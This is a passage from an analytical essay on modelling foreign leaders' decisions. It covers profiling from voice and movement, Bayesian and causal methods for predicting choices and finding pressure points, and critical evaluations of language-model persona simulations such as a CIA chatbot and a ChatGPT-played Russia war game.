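
In their second experiment, Harry and colleagues tested how language models use a psychological profile once they have one. They gave three models 127 questions, each from a user whose profile they described, such as distressed and vulnerable or driven and assertive. The models changed their answers when they saw any profile, but which profile it was made little difference. These were small or older models, and they were replying to the user rather than imitating one. Still, a developer who adds "the leader is currently frightened" to a model's instructions should test whether the output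 changes in the right way, because it may hardly change at all.

### Voice and movement

Recordings carry information that a transcript loses, such as a tremor in the voice, which a leader's staff cannot script. The best evidence on voice comes from Dietrich, Enos and Sen (2019), who measured vocal pitch in more than 3,000 hours of United States Supreme Court hearings. They found that a justice's pitch helped to predict the justice's eventual vote, beyond what the words and the legal facts revealed. But they had thirty years of recordings and a recorded vote at the end of each case, and nobody has a comparable archive of a president deciding whether to go to war. Higher pitch is also hard to interpret, because it indicates arousal, which may come from fear, anger or poor sleep.

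The Pentagon has a longer history of studying leaders' movement. For years its Office of Net Assessment, a small unit for long-range strategic studies, funded research by Brenda Connors of the US Naval War College, who looked for characteristic patterns in how foreign leaders moved on video. In a 2008 study of Putin, obtained by *USA Today* in 2015, Connors argued from his movements that something had disrupted his neurological development in infancy. Connors proposed a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, and believed it affected all his decisions.

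Connors acknowledged that only a brain scan could confirm this, though doctors diagnose autism by observing the person and taking an account of early childhood, not from brain scans. Stephen Porges, a specialist whose work the study drew on, told the newspaper that he had not seen the finished report and would back off from saying that Putin had Asperger's. He did think that Putin looked defensive in large gatherings and that American officials would do better to meet him somewhere quiet.

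Anyone who had watched Putin at a summit could have suggested a quiet room, and that advice would do little harm if it were wrong. A wrong diagnosis would do more damage, because an official who believes that a disorder shapes all of Putin's decisions may stop looking for his reasons and may read a deliberate signal as a symptom. To infer an injury in infancy from stiffness on video, Connors also needed to know how many people without the condition move the same way, and could have started by studying former intelligence officers with Putin's training.

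The general method has some published support. Connors and two colleagues reported in 2013 that movement profiles of twelve military officers predicted how they approached a set of hypothetical decisions three months later, such as how much information they asked for. This was a proper test because the predictions came first, but it was very small. The officers had been interviewed for two hours each for this purpose, whereas Connors had only footage of Putin, much of it from official occasions. The study also concerned decision-making style, which is very different from a medical condition.

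Later in 2015, neurologists writing in the *British Medical Journal* discussed why Putin swings his left arm when he walks but keeps his right arm almost still. This can be an early sign of Parkinson's disease, but the neurologists suggested that he had learned it in the KGB, whose training manual told officers to keep the weapon hand close to the chest while walking. Their explanation is also unproven. Dyson and Parent cite the article among attempts at remote diagnosis that "do not inspire much confidence", and they declined to judge Putin's sanity from his words for the same reason. Software can now track every joint in an ordinary news clip, but even a very precise measurement of his arm movement would not show which explanation was right.

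## From a profile to a predicted choice and a pressure point

A profile describes a leader, but a government in a crisis needs to know what the leader will do and whether a threat or an offer would change that choice. To predict this, modellers give a simulated leader goals, a tolerance for risk and beliefs about the situation, much as DARPA (2025) asked bidders for Kallisti to do. They then calculate how attractive each option would look to that leader and assume that the leader usually takes the most attractive one.

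### Predicting a choice

Leaders make mistakes, so a model that always predicted the best option would fail at the first surprise. Most modellers therefore assume noisy rationality, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

P(a | b, g) = exp(β × U(a, b, g)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(a′, b, g))

- P(a | b, g) is the probability that the leader takes action a, given beliefs b and goals g.
- U(a, b, g) is how much the leader expects to gain from a, judged by those beliefs and goals.
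- β (beta) is how reliably the leader picks the better option. At 0 the choice is random, and at high values the leader almost always picks the best.
- exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Σ adds up the results for every option a′ open to the leader, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the same formula in terms of costs, with a minus sign in front of β.

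Suppose a leader thinks an invasion has a 0.5 chance of success, values success at 10 and counts failure as a loss of 8. Invading is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, and holding back is worth 0. The leader invades with probability 0.73 if β is 1 and 0.95 if β is 3. A threat that raises the loss to 12 makes invading worth −1, which lowers the probability of invasion from 0.73 to 0.27 if β is 1.

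Leaders who tolerate more risk give less weight to losses. A leader who counts every loss at half its size values the same invasion at 3 before the threat and 2 after it, so the probability of invading falls only from 0.95 to 0.88. The threat that deterred the first leader barely affects this one, and an analyst who misjudged the leader's appetite for risk would mispredict its effect. *Decision Analysis & Applications*, a page by the American defence contractor NSI, describes a prototype built for US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces. The prototype tested how far an actor's preferred option depended on the appetite for risk and rules of thumb the actor was assumed to have.

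The numbers usually come from experts. Researchers at the University of Washington built a program called PORTEND that represents political actors by what they want, how much they care about each issue, how much power they have and who influences them. The researchers took all the data from surveys of analysts. PORTEND can merge the answers into one composite analyst, which averages out individual mistakes but also hides disagreements.

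### Learning from what the leader does

Analysts can also run the formula backwards, from an action to the kind of leader who would have taken it. They define several types, each a combination of goals, beliefs and risk tolerance, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(t | a) = P(a | t) × P(t) ÷ Σ P(a | t′) × P(t′)

Here t is one type, and the prior, P(t), is the probability that the leader is of that type before the new evidence. The likelihood, P(a | t), is the probability that a leader of that type would take action a, which the noisy-choice formula can supply. Σ adds up the product P(a | t′)P(t′) for every type t′ on the list. P(t | a) is the updated probability of type t, and it becomes the prior for the next action.

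Researchers who build algorithmic theories of mind call this inverse planning. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses it to infer goals and beliefs together, updating both after every step. The program also needs to work out what the person could have seen. Otherwise, it could mistake a leader who never received a private warning for one who defied it. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), these methods give a principled account of behaviour once somebody has specified the variables, how they depend on one another and how strongly each piece of evidence counts. Specifying all this is most of the work when modelling political behaviour.

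In a simple example, analysts think a leader is either type A, who mainly seeks status, or type B, who mainly seeks to survive in office. They have no reason to favour either type, so they give each a probability of 0.5. The leader then publicly refuses a demand, which the analysts think type A would do with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the leader is type A is now (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.67.

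To get a concession, the government is considering either sanctions on the elite around the leader or an offer that lets the leader save face. The analysts estimate how likely each type of leader is to concede under each option, then weight these estimates by the probabilities of the types. The estimated probability of a concession is 0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.33 with sanctions and 0.43 with the offer.

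| Action | Concession if type A | Concession if type B | Overall, if A is more likely to refuse (0.8 against 0.4) | Overall, if B is more likely to refuse (0.7 against 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the elite | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Face-saving offer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The last column shows what happens if another analyst reads the refusal differently. This analyst thinks a ruler clinging to office would not dare look weak in front of the generals, and so estimates the probability of a refusal at 0.5 for type A and 0.7 for type B. The probability of type A then falls to 0.42, and sanctions come out ahead by 0.43 to 0.38. The leader's behavior and the estimates of how each type responds to pressure are unchanged. Because the two actions were tied at 0.40 before the refusal, the advice depends entirely on which type the analysts consider more likely to refuse.

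Both readings are plausible. If a summary contained only "recommended: face-saving offer", readers would not learn how easily the recommendation could have been the opposite, or that the offer will probably fail, since its chance of success is 0.43.

The same arithmetic shows why a government might want to test a leader before acting. With the first set of likelihoods, the leader refuses the demand with probability 0.6, and the offer then has a 0.43 chance of success. If the leader does not refuse, type B becomes more likely and sanctions have a 0.50 chance. Choosing after seeing the response therefore succeeds with probability 0.46, compared with 0.40 for choosing without the test. This is the logic behind the "probing actions" that Roff (2018) described in DARPA's COMPASS, though it assumes that making the demand has no downside and that the leader is not putting on an act for those watching.

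### What makes something a pressure point

In formal terms, a search for a pressure point is a search for the action a that makes this difference as large as possible:

P(y | do(a)) − P(y | do(nothing))

Here y is the wanted decision, and "do" means that the government takes the action itself rather than observing cases in which somebody took it. The pressure point is the trait or circumstance of the leader that the best action works on, such as a wish for status or a dependence on the elite. Subtracting the result of doing nothing is important because the leader might have conceded anyway. If the leader in the example would have done so with probability 0.45, the sanctions and the offer would both make a concession less likely.

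Software has searched for pressure points in roughly this way since the 1990s. In *Influencing Global Situations*, Rosen and Smith describe SIAM, a program they developed at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. Experts draw a network of events that lead to a leader's decision. For each link, they estimate how the effect would change if the cause were certainly true and if it were certainly false. The program combines these estimates into a probability for the final decision. Its "Pressure Points" function then switches each starting event from certainly false to certainly true and ranks the events by how much the decision's probability changes.

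Rosen and Smith's example was the decision "Saddam decides to withdraw from Kuwait peacefully". The top-ranked event was King Fahd of Saudi Arabia letting in foreign troops, which would help convince Saddam that the United States was resolved to push him out. They note that pressing the king could also disturb oil prices, anger Saudi Arabia's partners in the oil cartel OPEC and raise Saddam's standing in the Arab world. These effects might all make Saddam less willing to leave.

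Rosen and Smith call the ranking relative and warn that no single right answer should come out of it. The ranking also measures how much an event would matter if it went from impossible to certain, which may be a far larger change than any real policy could achieve. Experts can override a result that contradicts their intuition and adjust the links until they agree. This makes SIAM a good way to organise an argument among experts, but a network they have tuned to match their views cannot confirm those views.

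### Cause and correlation

The "do" in the definition is easy to overlook. Vonk's (2026) doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *From inference to influence*, uses deterrent messages to illustrate this. Militarily strong states may be readier to warn adversaries explicitly rather than vaguely, and adversaries are less willing to attack strong states whatever they say. Explicit warnings could therefore be followed by fewer attacks even if their wording had no effect.

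Suppose half of states are strong and half are weak. Strong states warn explicitly 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent of the time. Adversaries attack 10 per cent of strong states and 50 per cent of weak ones, regardless of how the warning is worded. Attacks will then follow 18 per cent of the explicit warnings and 42 per cent of the vague ones. Software trained on these records would predict that explicit wording cuts the risk of attack by more than half, even though the wording has no effect.

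Vonk's correction compares like with like and then averages over strength:

P(attack | do(explicit)) = Σ P(attack | explicit, c) × P(c)

where c is the state's capability, strong or weak. With these figures the answer is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, and it is the same for vague warnings. But analysts can only correct for something they have measured. They can count tanks, but an adversary's private determination to attack also affects both the warnings it receives and what it does next, and nobody has a table of that.

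A modeller can avoid the statistical problem by asking experts for the effect of each action directly. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) did this for a state that fears a cyberattack on its power grid, ports and other essential services. Nothing in their model influences the defender's choice, so choosing a measure and observing that choice are mathematically equivalent. They took the costs and effects of five measures from the literature and a survey of seven mostly junior analysts, and ran 1,000 variants of the model.

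Restricting the adversary's access to the defender's market was most often the best measure. Its performance depended most on its cost and its assumed chance of deterring the attack, which is what the defender would like to find out. When Vonk and colleagues instead modeled the adversary as choosing rationally with known payoffs, sharing intelligence with allies did better than market restrictions wherever both were enough to deter, because it was cheaper. The recommended measure therefore depended on how they represented the adversary's mind. They call their data "semi-synthetic" and treat the general pattern as more reliable than the ranking, which seems right.

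A leader can also work around the pressure. Ramiah, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation*, point out that standard causal models assume that the people affected by an action will not intelligently try to frustrate it. That assumption is reasonable for most medical treatments but rarely for actions against an adversary. A ruler who hears that sanctions are meant to turn the elite against him may arrest its wavering members first. Ramiah and colleagues, two of whom work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, add the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge to the model so that it can also predict the reaction. But the defender then has to assume that the adversary sees the same causes and effects as the defender does.

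Even perfect knowledge of the types may not be enough to predict the adversary's choice. In one of Vonk's examples, a state threatens to retaliate against an adversary who has a one-in-four chance of being vulnerable to retaliation and is otherwise protected from it. The game has two stable outcomes, one where the threat is real and one where it is a bluff. The protected type attacks in both, but the vulnerable type attacks only when the threat is a bluff. The payoffs and probabilities are the same in both outcomes, so no profile of the adversary can show which will happen, because that depends on what each side expects of the other.

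### Goals, beliefs and irrationality

So far the analysts have had a short list of types, but someone has to decide which types belong on it, and behaviour alone cannot settle that. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds them. The two goals are opposites, but each leads to the same call when paired with a suitable belief.

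A leader who keeps an army on a border presents the same puzzle. He may want the neighbour's land and be waiting for better odds, or he may want only to be left alone and expect an attack.

If Alice acts rationally, watching her play other hands, such as one in which she could see Bob's cards, would help to separate her goals from her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns people who may not act rationally. They treat a person as a goal plus a planner, which is the process, biases included, that turns the goal into behaviour. They prove that any goal is compatible with any behaviour by pairing the goal with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. More data does not help, since the result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

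Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Among the simplest explanations are that the leader has no goals and just acts this way, and that his only goal is to do exactly what he does. If "he wants security and pursues it fairly well" fits the record, then "he wants insecurity and gets everything backwards" fits equally well and is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the explanations people find sensible are more complicated than the silly ones.

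Prediction is still possible. All the compatible explanations match the behaviour they were fitted to, so an agency that knew how a leader would respond to every threat and offer could ignore his goals. But an agency has only a few dozen past decisions to work from, and the explanations give different predictions of how he would respond to a threat that nobody has yet made.

People often agree when they guess each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and which mistakes are normal. They call these "normative assumptions", and no amount of observation can supply them. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An American team modelling a foreign leader could therefore go wrong by trusting its own sense of what is reasonable.

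Modellers therefore build in further assumptions, many of which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review:

- Mistakes are random, as in the noisy-choice formula. This goes wrong when a leader makes the same mistake again and again, because the model will take the mistake for a preference.
- People discount the future in a particular way. Most models apply a constant rate, but psychologists find that people give extra weight to the present, which matters for sanctions that take two years to hurt.
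- Attitudes to risk follow a known pattern.
- Goals stay the same across settings, so that behaviour in one can clarify behaviour in another.
- The modeller knows the person's options. A leader who seems to have rejected talks may never have believed that talks were available.

Some researchers try to learn the biases from data instead, but Skalse and Abate report that this has run into serious practical difficulties. They regard every model of behaviour as wrong to some degree, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred goals. One study they cite found that a wrong model can distort them badly, but that the distortion shrinks as the model improves. Improving the assumptions is therefore worthwhile, even though nobody can make them entirely true. A leader's speeches can also help if he means what he says, because they are separate evidence about his goals and beliefs.

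### When the strategy changes

Bayes' rule as described above assumes that the leader's type is fixed. Suppose the leader from the first example refuses ten demands in a row. If analysts count each refusal as separate evidence, the odds on type A double each time and reach 1,024 to 1. Then the leader begins to accept demands, which type A does with probability 0.2 and type B with probability 0.6. Each acceptance divides the odds by three, so the model would favour type B only after seven in a row, and the crisis might be over by then.

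The usual remedy is a model in which the type can change between observations, such as the dynamic Bayesian networks that Ramiah and colleagues mention. Older observations then count for less. If the analysts allow a 10 per cent chance of a switch before each new observation, ten refusals bring the probability of type A to only about 0.90. One acceptance then lowers it to 0.61, and a second to 0.32.

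A model that quickly discounts old evidence will also change its estimate too much after a single polite gesture or a deliberate feint. The analysts have to choose the switching rate, and since a leader may change strategy only once or twice in a career, the record provides little evidence for what it should be. The refusals may not be independent either, because a leader who has said no in public may repeat it just to avoid backing down. DARPA's proposal to split a strategy into "basis vectors" would track a changing mixture instead of a switch between types, but analysts would still have to choose how fast to let the mixture change.

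Planners also need to know when an action will take effect. A sanction that works after eighteen months is of little use against an invasion expected within a month. In a paper on NSI's website, Elder and Levis (2017) used a Timed Influence Net, which is related to SIAM's networks and includes delays, to model how Russia makes decisions in the gray zone.

### Two models of Saddam Hussein

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND built a war-gaming system of about a million lines of code, with artificial agents for the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries. Hardly anyone used the whole system. In *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases*, a 2003 collection, Kulick and Davis conclude that a model this large costs too much for the insight it gives and that senior officials will not act on output they cannot understand. Davis instead developed what he called synthetic cognitive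 models, which describe a leader's reasoning in a few diagrams and tables of ordinary words.

These models assume limited rationality. The leader considers a reasonable set of options and compares the likely, best and worst outcome of each, but does not calculate expected values and may be badly misinformed. A cautious leader gives the worst outcome a lot of weight, while a gambler looks mostly at the best. Davis also built in the psychological finding that people accept more risk when their present situation is very bad. If that applies to heads of state, pressure that worsens a leader's position could also make the leader more willing to take risks.

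In 1990 Davis and his colleague John Arquilla applied the method to Saddam. Their first model matched the intelligence community's best estimate, a pragmatic, chastened ruler who was short of money and wanted higher oil prices and debt relief. The second drew on his more bombastic speeches and described a ruler who was also short of money, but who suspected an American and Gulf conspiracy, had contempt for American willpower and wanted to be a great man of history. Debt relief might have satisfied the first ruler, but probably not the second.

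That July they ran a war game for American officials, who spent two hours insisting that Saddam was bluffing before they worked through what would happen if he was not. He invaded Kuwait a few weeks later. Davis recounts that one participant, a senior intelligence officer, was perhaps the first to realise during the crisis that the invasion was coming. This is one success, reported by the man who built the models. The second model would have been wrong if Saddam had not invaded, but it could still have been useful, because its purpose was to make officials plan for a possibility they had dismissed. Davis thought they had dismissed it because they assumed Saddam was as prudent as they were.

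He therefore warned against comparing the models and picking a winner. Leaders change their minds, so the model that fits today may not fit next month. The two-type example shows another advantage of keeping both models. Sanctions succeed with probability 0.2 or 0.6 depending on the type, and the offer with probability 0.5 or 0.3. A government that wants to avoid the worst result would choose the offer however it interprets the refusal, because the offer's lower probability is 0.3 and that of sanctions is 0.2. This is a stronger reason than a ten-point lead that depends on one disputed estimate. The two models can still both be wrong, and no calculation will reveal a third type that was left out of them.

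Simple tables also make errors easier to see. Davis gives one for whether a leader will escalate, based on the leader's values, prospects, mental state and physical capability. If all four favour escalation, the probability is 0.75, and without the capability it is zero. The zero exposes a flaw in the obvious alternative of adding up a score for each factor, which would let the other three factors make up for a lack of capability. The printed table also gives one combination of factors two different probabilities, 0.50 and 0.25, and leaves another combination out. This is evidently a misprint, which anyone who reads the nine rows can catch, but a similar error among hundreds of conditional probabilities in a network could go unnoticed for years.

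The useful work on Saddam took days and weeks, although Davis thought better tools might bring it close to real time. He also accepted that nobody can validate such a model in the normal sense. He suggested instead asking whether its logic is reasonable and its range of values fits what people know, and having experts debate it.

Debate will catch some errors, but experts can be too easily impressed. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes a blind test of CADET, a program that drafts battle plans for the US Army. Nine officers gave its plans an average grade of 4.2 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for plans by human staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CADET only applied stock rules for how an enemy reacts to each move, without looking ahead. Yet its plans seemed to counter the enemy several moves ahead, and the judges never felt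 that it took too little account of the adversary.

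## Language models that play foreign leaders

Davis and Arquilla spent days and weeks on their two models of Saddam Hussein. Anyone with a commercial language model can now ask it to answer as Saddam would and get a reply in seconds. A persona simulation is a language model instructed or trained to answer as a particular leader or government would. Nobody has to write down the leader's goals, options or appetite for risk, because the model fills them in from its training text. This makes persona simulations easy to create but hard to check.

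### How a persona simulation is built

A developer starts with a general model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, which was trained on a lot of text about any famous leader, most of it written by other people. The developer then adds a profile of the leader, such as trait scores or an analyst's narrative, and documents such as recent speeches or intelligence reports. If there are too many documents for the model to process at once, a search program picks out the passages relevant to each question. The developer also writes instructions that specify the role, the situation, what the leader knows and the format of the answer. Some developers train the model further on the leader's own words, which can make it sound more like the leader without bringing its decisions closer to the leader's.

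The developer then asks the same question many times, and the answers vary because language models choose their words partly at random. If the simulated leader withdraws in 700 of 1,000 runs, the software might report a 70 per cent chance of withdrawal, with a margin of error of about 3 points. That margin only describes how precisely the runs measure the model's behaviour. If the model misrepresents the real leader, the estimate can be wrong by much more than 3 points, and more runs will not correct it.

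The spread of answers also depends on a setting called temperature, *T*. If the model gives option *i* a probability *p*ᵢ when *T* is 1, then at other temperatures the probability becomes:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where Σ adds up the results for every option *j*. Temperature works like β in the noisy-choice formula turned upside down, so a high temperature means more random choices. Suppose the model gives withdrawing 0.5, staying put 0.3 and attacking 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of an attack is 11 per cent, and at a temperature of 2 it is 26 per cent. Nothing about the leader has changed. (In a written answer the setting acts on each word, so its effect on the final decision is less direct.) A more meaningful way to get a spread is to vary the profile, for example by running Davis's pragmatic Saddam and his grandiose one separately.

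Little has been published about such systems in government use. Vannevar Labs, an American defence contractor, has published one of the fuller accounts. In *Vannevar Engineering Case Study*, its engineer Rozi describes using language models for summarising, searching and "creative exploration", and conventional software for steps that need precision. Rozi reports that simply giving a model the company's data "fails completely". The company does not say what information about individual leaders, if any, it gives its simulated adversaries.

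### The CIA's chatbot

In January 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The Star's reprint, *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), describes the tool as an aid to the teams who profile leaders from secret and public information. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, called it "a fantastic example of an app that we were able to rapidly deploy". He was praising how fast and cheaply the agency had built it, and he did not say that its answers were accurate. At the time, the CIA was trying to attract more technology companies as suppliers.

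The article does not name the underlying model or the leaders it plays, or say whether anyone has compared its answers with what those leaders later did. Futurism added that it was unclear who had helped build the chatbot and how formally the agency had deployed it. Futurism presumed that the CIA had trained the model on intelligence and public information. That is possible, but the agency could also have left a commercial model unchanged and supplied documents with each question, which is usually quicker.

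Mulchandani had said more in 2024 about Osiris, a different CIA tool that summarises unclassified material. Fortune (2024) reported that Osiris used several commercial models, but that he would not name their makers or say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. He also said that analysts had to be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". Osiris can meet this standard by attaching notes to its summaries, but a persona simulation cannot easily do so. If a simulated president refuses to give up a port, analysts may be unable to tell whether the response came from an intercepted message, a newspaper column or chance.

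CIA officials have since said a lot about AI in public, but apparently nothing about this chatbot. In April 2026 the deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written with no human involvement. Ellis promised that AI "coworkers" would not do analysts' thinking for them, though he expected the software to help draft key judgments, which are a report's main conclusions. The director, Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said in June that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course along the way. Outsiders cannot tell whether analysts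 now use the leader chatbot every day or have dropped it.

### ChatGPT as Russia

The most detailed public test of a language model as an adversary took place in November 2025 at George Mason University's National Security Institute in Virginia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, under naval escort. The game lasted five turns. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

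The institute did not train the model further. Its instructions gave weights to Russian institutions, with the greatest weight for Putin's regime, and required one national decision each turn. They also set a penalty for escalation by averaging the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Because the penalty was an average, it could be low even when one risk was high. If the three risks were 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the penalty would be only 0.4, even though NATO would almost certainly strike back. Davis's table for escalation avoided this kind of flaw.

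The model kept up a coherent campaign. When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. This divided the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. They recognised the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniability as typically Russian. That is some evidence that the simulation was realistic, but they would also have recognised the mixture if the model had only reproduced the Western literature on Russian "grey-zone" tactics, which attachés read too.

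Four outside specialists on Russia also reviewed the game and complained mainly that the simulated Russia was too reasonable. It made no nuclear threats, sent no private messages between heads of state and never reacted out of proportion. It raised the pressure step by step, whatever NATO did. The instructions allowed the weights to change, for example by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but these changes were too small to make much difference. The simulated Russian state also ran smoothly, whereas real Russian operations suffer from corruption, poor communication and bad news that never reaches the top.

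Wolfe blames much of this on the instructions, which rewarded caution and described Putin's regime as an institution with a large weight. They contained nothing about his personal style, his tolerance for risk or what provokes him. The institute had not really asked the model to play Putin, so the game is weak evidence about whether a language model can. It was also a single game with an already dated model, and no human team played Russia for comparison. According to *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the American military's early attempts to replace human players with computer models produced more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons.

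Wolfe suggests adding a behavioural profile of the leader, with triggers such as a much greater appetite for risk after a humiliation. This would probably satisfy the reviewers, but only because the designers would have written the reviewers' opinion into the instructions. If experts believe that Putin lashes out when humiliated, and the model is instructed to portray him that way, their approval is not evidence of how Putin behaves. Rosen and Smith's SIAM had the same weakness.

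The model also made factual mistakes. In the first turn it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché objected that the convention does not provide for such zones. Yet Wolfe also credits the model with inventing a legal framework that forced a useful debate, apparently referring to the same episode. A real Russian government might well make a false legal claim on purpose, so the players could not tell whether this one was a bluff by the simulated Russia or a mistake by ChatGPT.

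### Comparisons with students and advisory groups

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with graduate students at American universities. The students had played four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and, in each round, picked an economic, a security and a political action from menus of three to six options. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and menus.

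In the first round, the share of model choices that matched the students' ranged from 0.25 for Grok to 0.54 for Gemini. In the second round, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.33, about the same as the 0.17 to 0.33 expected from picking at random among three to six options.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall in agreement as a sign that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. The change in the mix of scenarios between rounds could also explain much of the fall. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so its 18 decisions are among the 63 in the first round but not the 45 in the second. Gemini matched 34 decisions in the first round and 15 in the second. In the extreme case where it matched all 18 wildfire decisions, it would have matched only 16 of the other 45, almost the same as in the second round.

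The other explanation is that the students had information the model lacked. They heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. Under the published prompt, the model had to give its moves for both rounds in a single answer, so it chose the second without seeing the results of the first. It had to act as an analyst deciding for every country in turn, which is different from playing a particular leader. The model was also compared with students rather than heads of state. Even two groups of students would often disagree, and it is hard to say whether 0.54 is a good score without knowing how often.

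Solopova and colleagues also found that the models mostly justified their choices in cooperative terms and rarely spoke openly of power or rivalry. "Strategic stability and de-escalation" was the main argument in about a third of the explanations. But that category includes deterrence and the balance of power as well as restraint, so some of these explanations may have been less friendly than the label suggests. Models behaved differently in Payne's (2026) *Shall we play a game?*, where they played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers and attempted both deception and intimidation.

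A better-controlled study appeared on 30 November 2026. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tried to reproduce experiments that the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues had published in 2022. More than 3,000 people had discussed foreign-policy problems in online groups, either as equals or as advisers to a leader who made the final choice. Each experiment changed one detail:

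- whether a choice about an epidemic was described in terms of lives lost or lives saved (people take more risks to avoid losses);
- how many people died in a military incident, which can affect whether others see it as deliberate;
- whether a proposal appeared to come from an adversary.

Zhu and colleagues replaced each participant with a copy of GPT-4o given a persona drawn from the original survey. The copies read a shared chat, decided whether to contribute and then recorded their decisions privately. Three experiments with two kinds of group gave six results to reproduce. The simulated groups got the direction of the effect right in five. Random guessing would get at least five right about one time in nine. On a stricter test, which also required a match on whether each effect was statistically clear, the simulated groups reproduced four results.

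This is a respectable result for predicting how people in general react to a change in circumstances, but a profiler wants to know how one unusual person will react, and here the simulation had no success. Zhu and colleagues ran 108 checks, using individual participants, on whether a characteristic such as ideology or personality changed the response to the experiment. Humans and models agreed in 91 checks, all of them cases where neither showed a clear effect. The humans showed six clear effects that the models missed, and the models showed eleven that the humans did not. Answering "no effect" every time would have matched the humans in 102 of the 108 checks.

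The simulated answers also added little to real data. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the human participants in the individual experiments, adding the model's predictions reduced the average error in the estimated effects from about 0.086 to 0.085. When the remaining participants were unrepresentative, the predictions reduced the error in only 41 per cent of trials. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which experiments to run on people, and their evidence supports that limited use.

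### How the answers go wrong

A model's picture of a leader comes largely from what others have written about him, so its default is the public stereotype. If commentators call a president reckless, the persona may be reckless even when secret records show a cautious man. The persona may also reflect a stereotype of politicians in general. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had language models vote as real members of the parliament and found that the models leaned to the centre-left, even when given invented debates that should have pulled a persona's position elsewhere. Additional information about a politician helped to steer the model, which supports using detailed profiles. But Harry and colleagues found that a profile does not always have the intended effect.

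Simulated people also tend to resemble one another too closely. In two of Zhu and colleagues' three experiments, members of simulated groups ended up closer together than members of human groups. In the third, on an epidemic, the simulated advisory groups disagreed slightly more than the real ones (a variance of 0.178 against 0.142). Too little variation is dangerous in a crisis because the rare response is often the one planners most need to prepare for. If a leader has a 10 per cent chance of ordering an attack but the persona orders one in only 1 per cent of runs, a planner who reads twenty runs has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no attack.

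Small changes in wording can affect a simulation as much as the leader's character. In the military-incident experiment, the scenario contained the phrase "without further information". In response, the simulated advisers agreed that they should gather more information and gave less weight to the number of deaths. A planner who left out those three words might have got a different forecast. The choice of model and role matters too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when playing the United States. An agency could at least measure these effects by rewording each question a dozen ways and switching models.

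Testing a persona on history has a different problem, because the model's training data already includes the outcome. A simulated Saddam who invades Kuwait in August 1990 may be repeating published accounts. Removing the names only partly helps, since an indebted ruler with a large army, a recent eight-year war and a small, rich neighbour is easy to identify. Zhu and colleagues' results may have the same problem. Kertzer's experiments came out two years before GPT-4o, and the epidemic problem, which the simulated groups reproduced best, is a version of one of the most famous experiments in psychology. Recording predictions before the event would address this, but national leaders make few decisions of this kind and there is no established set of test questions for foreign policy.

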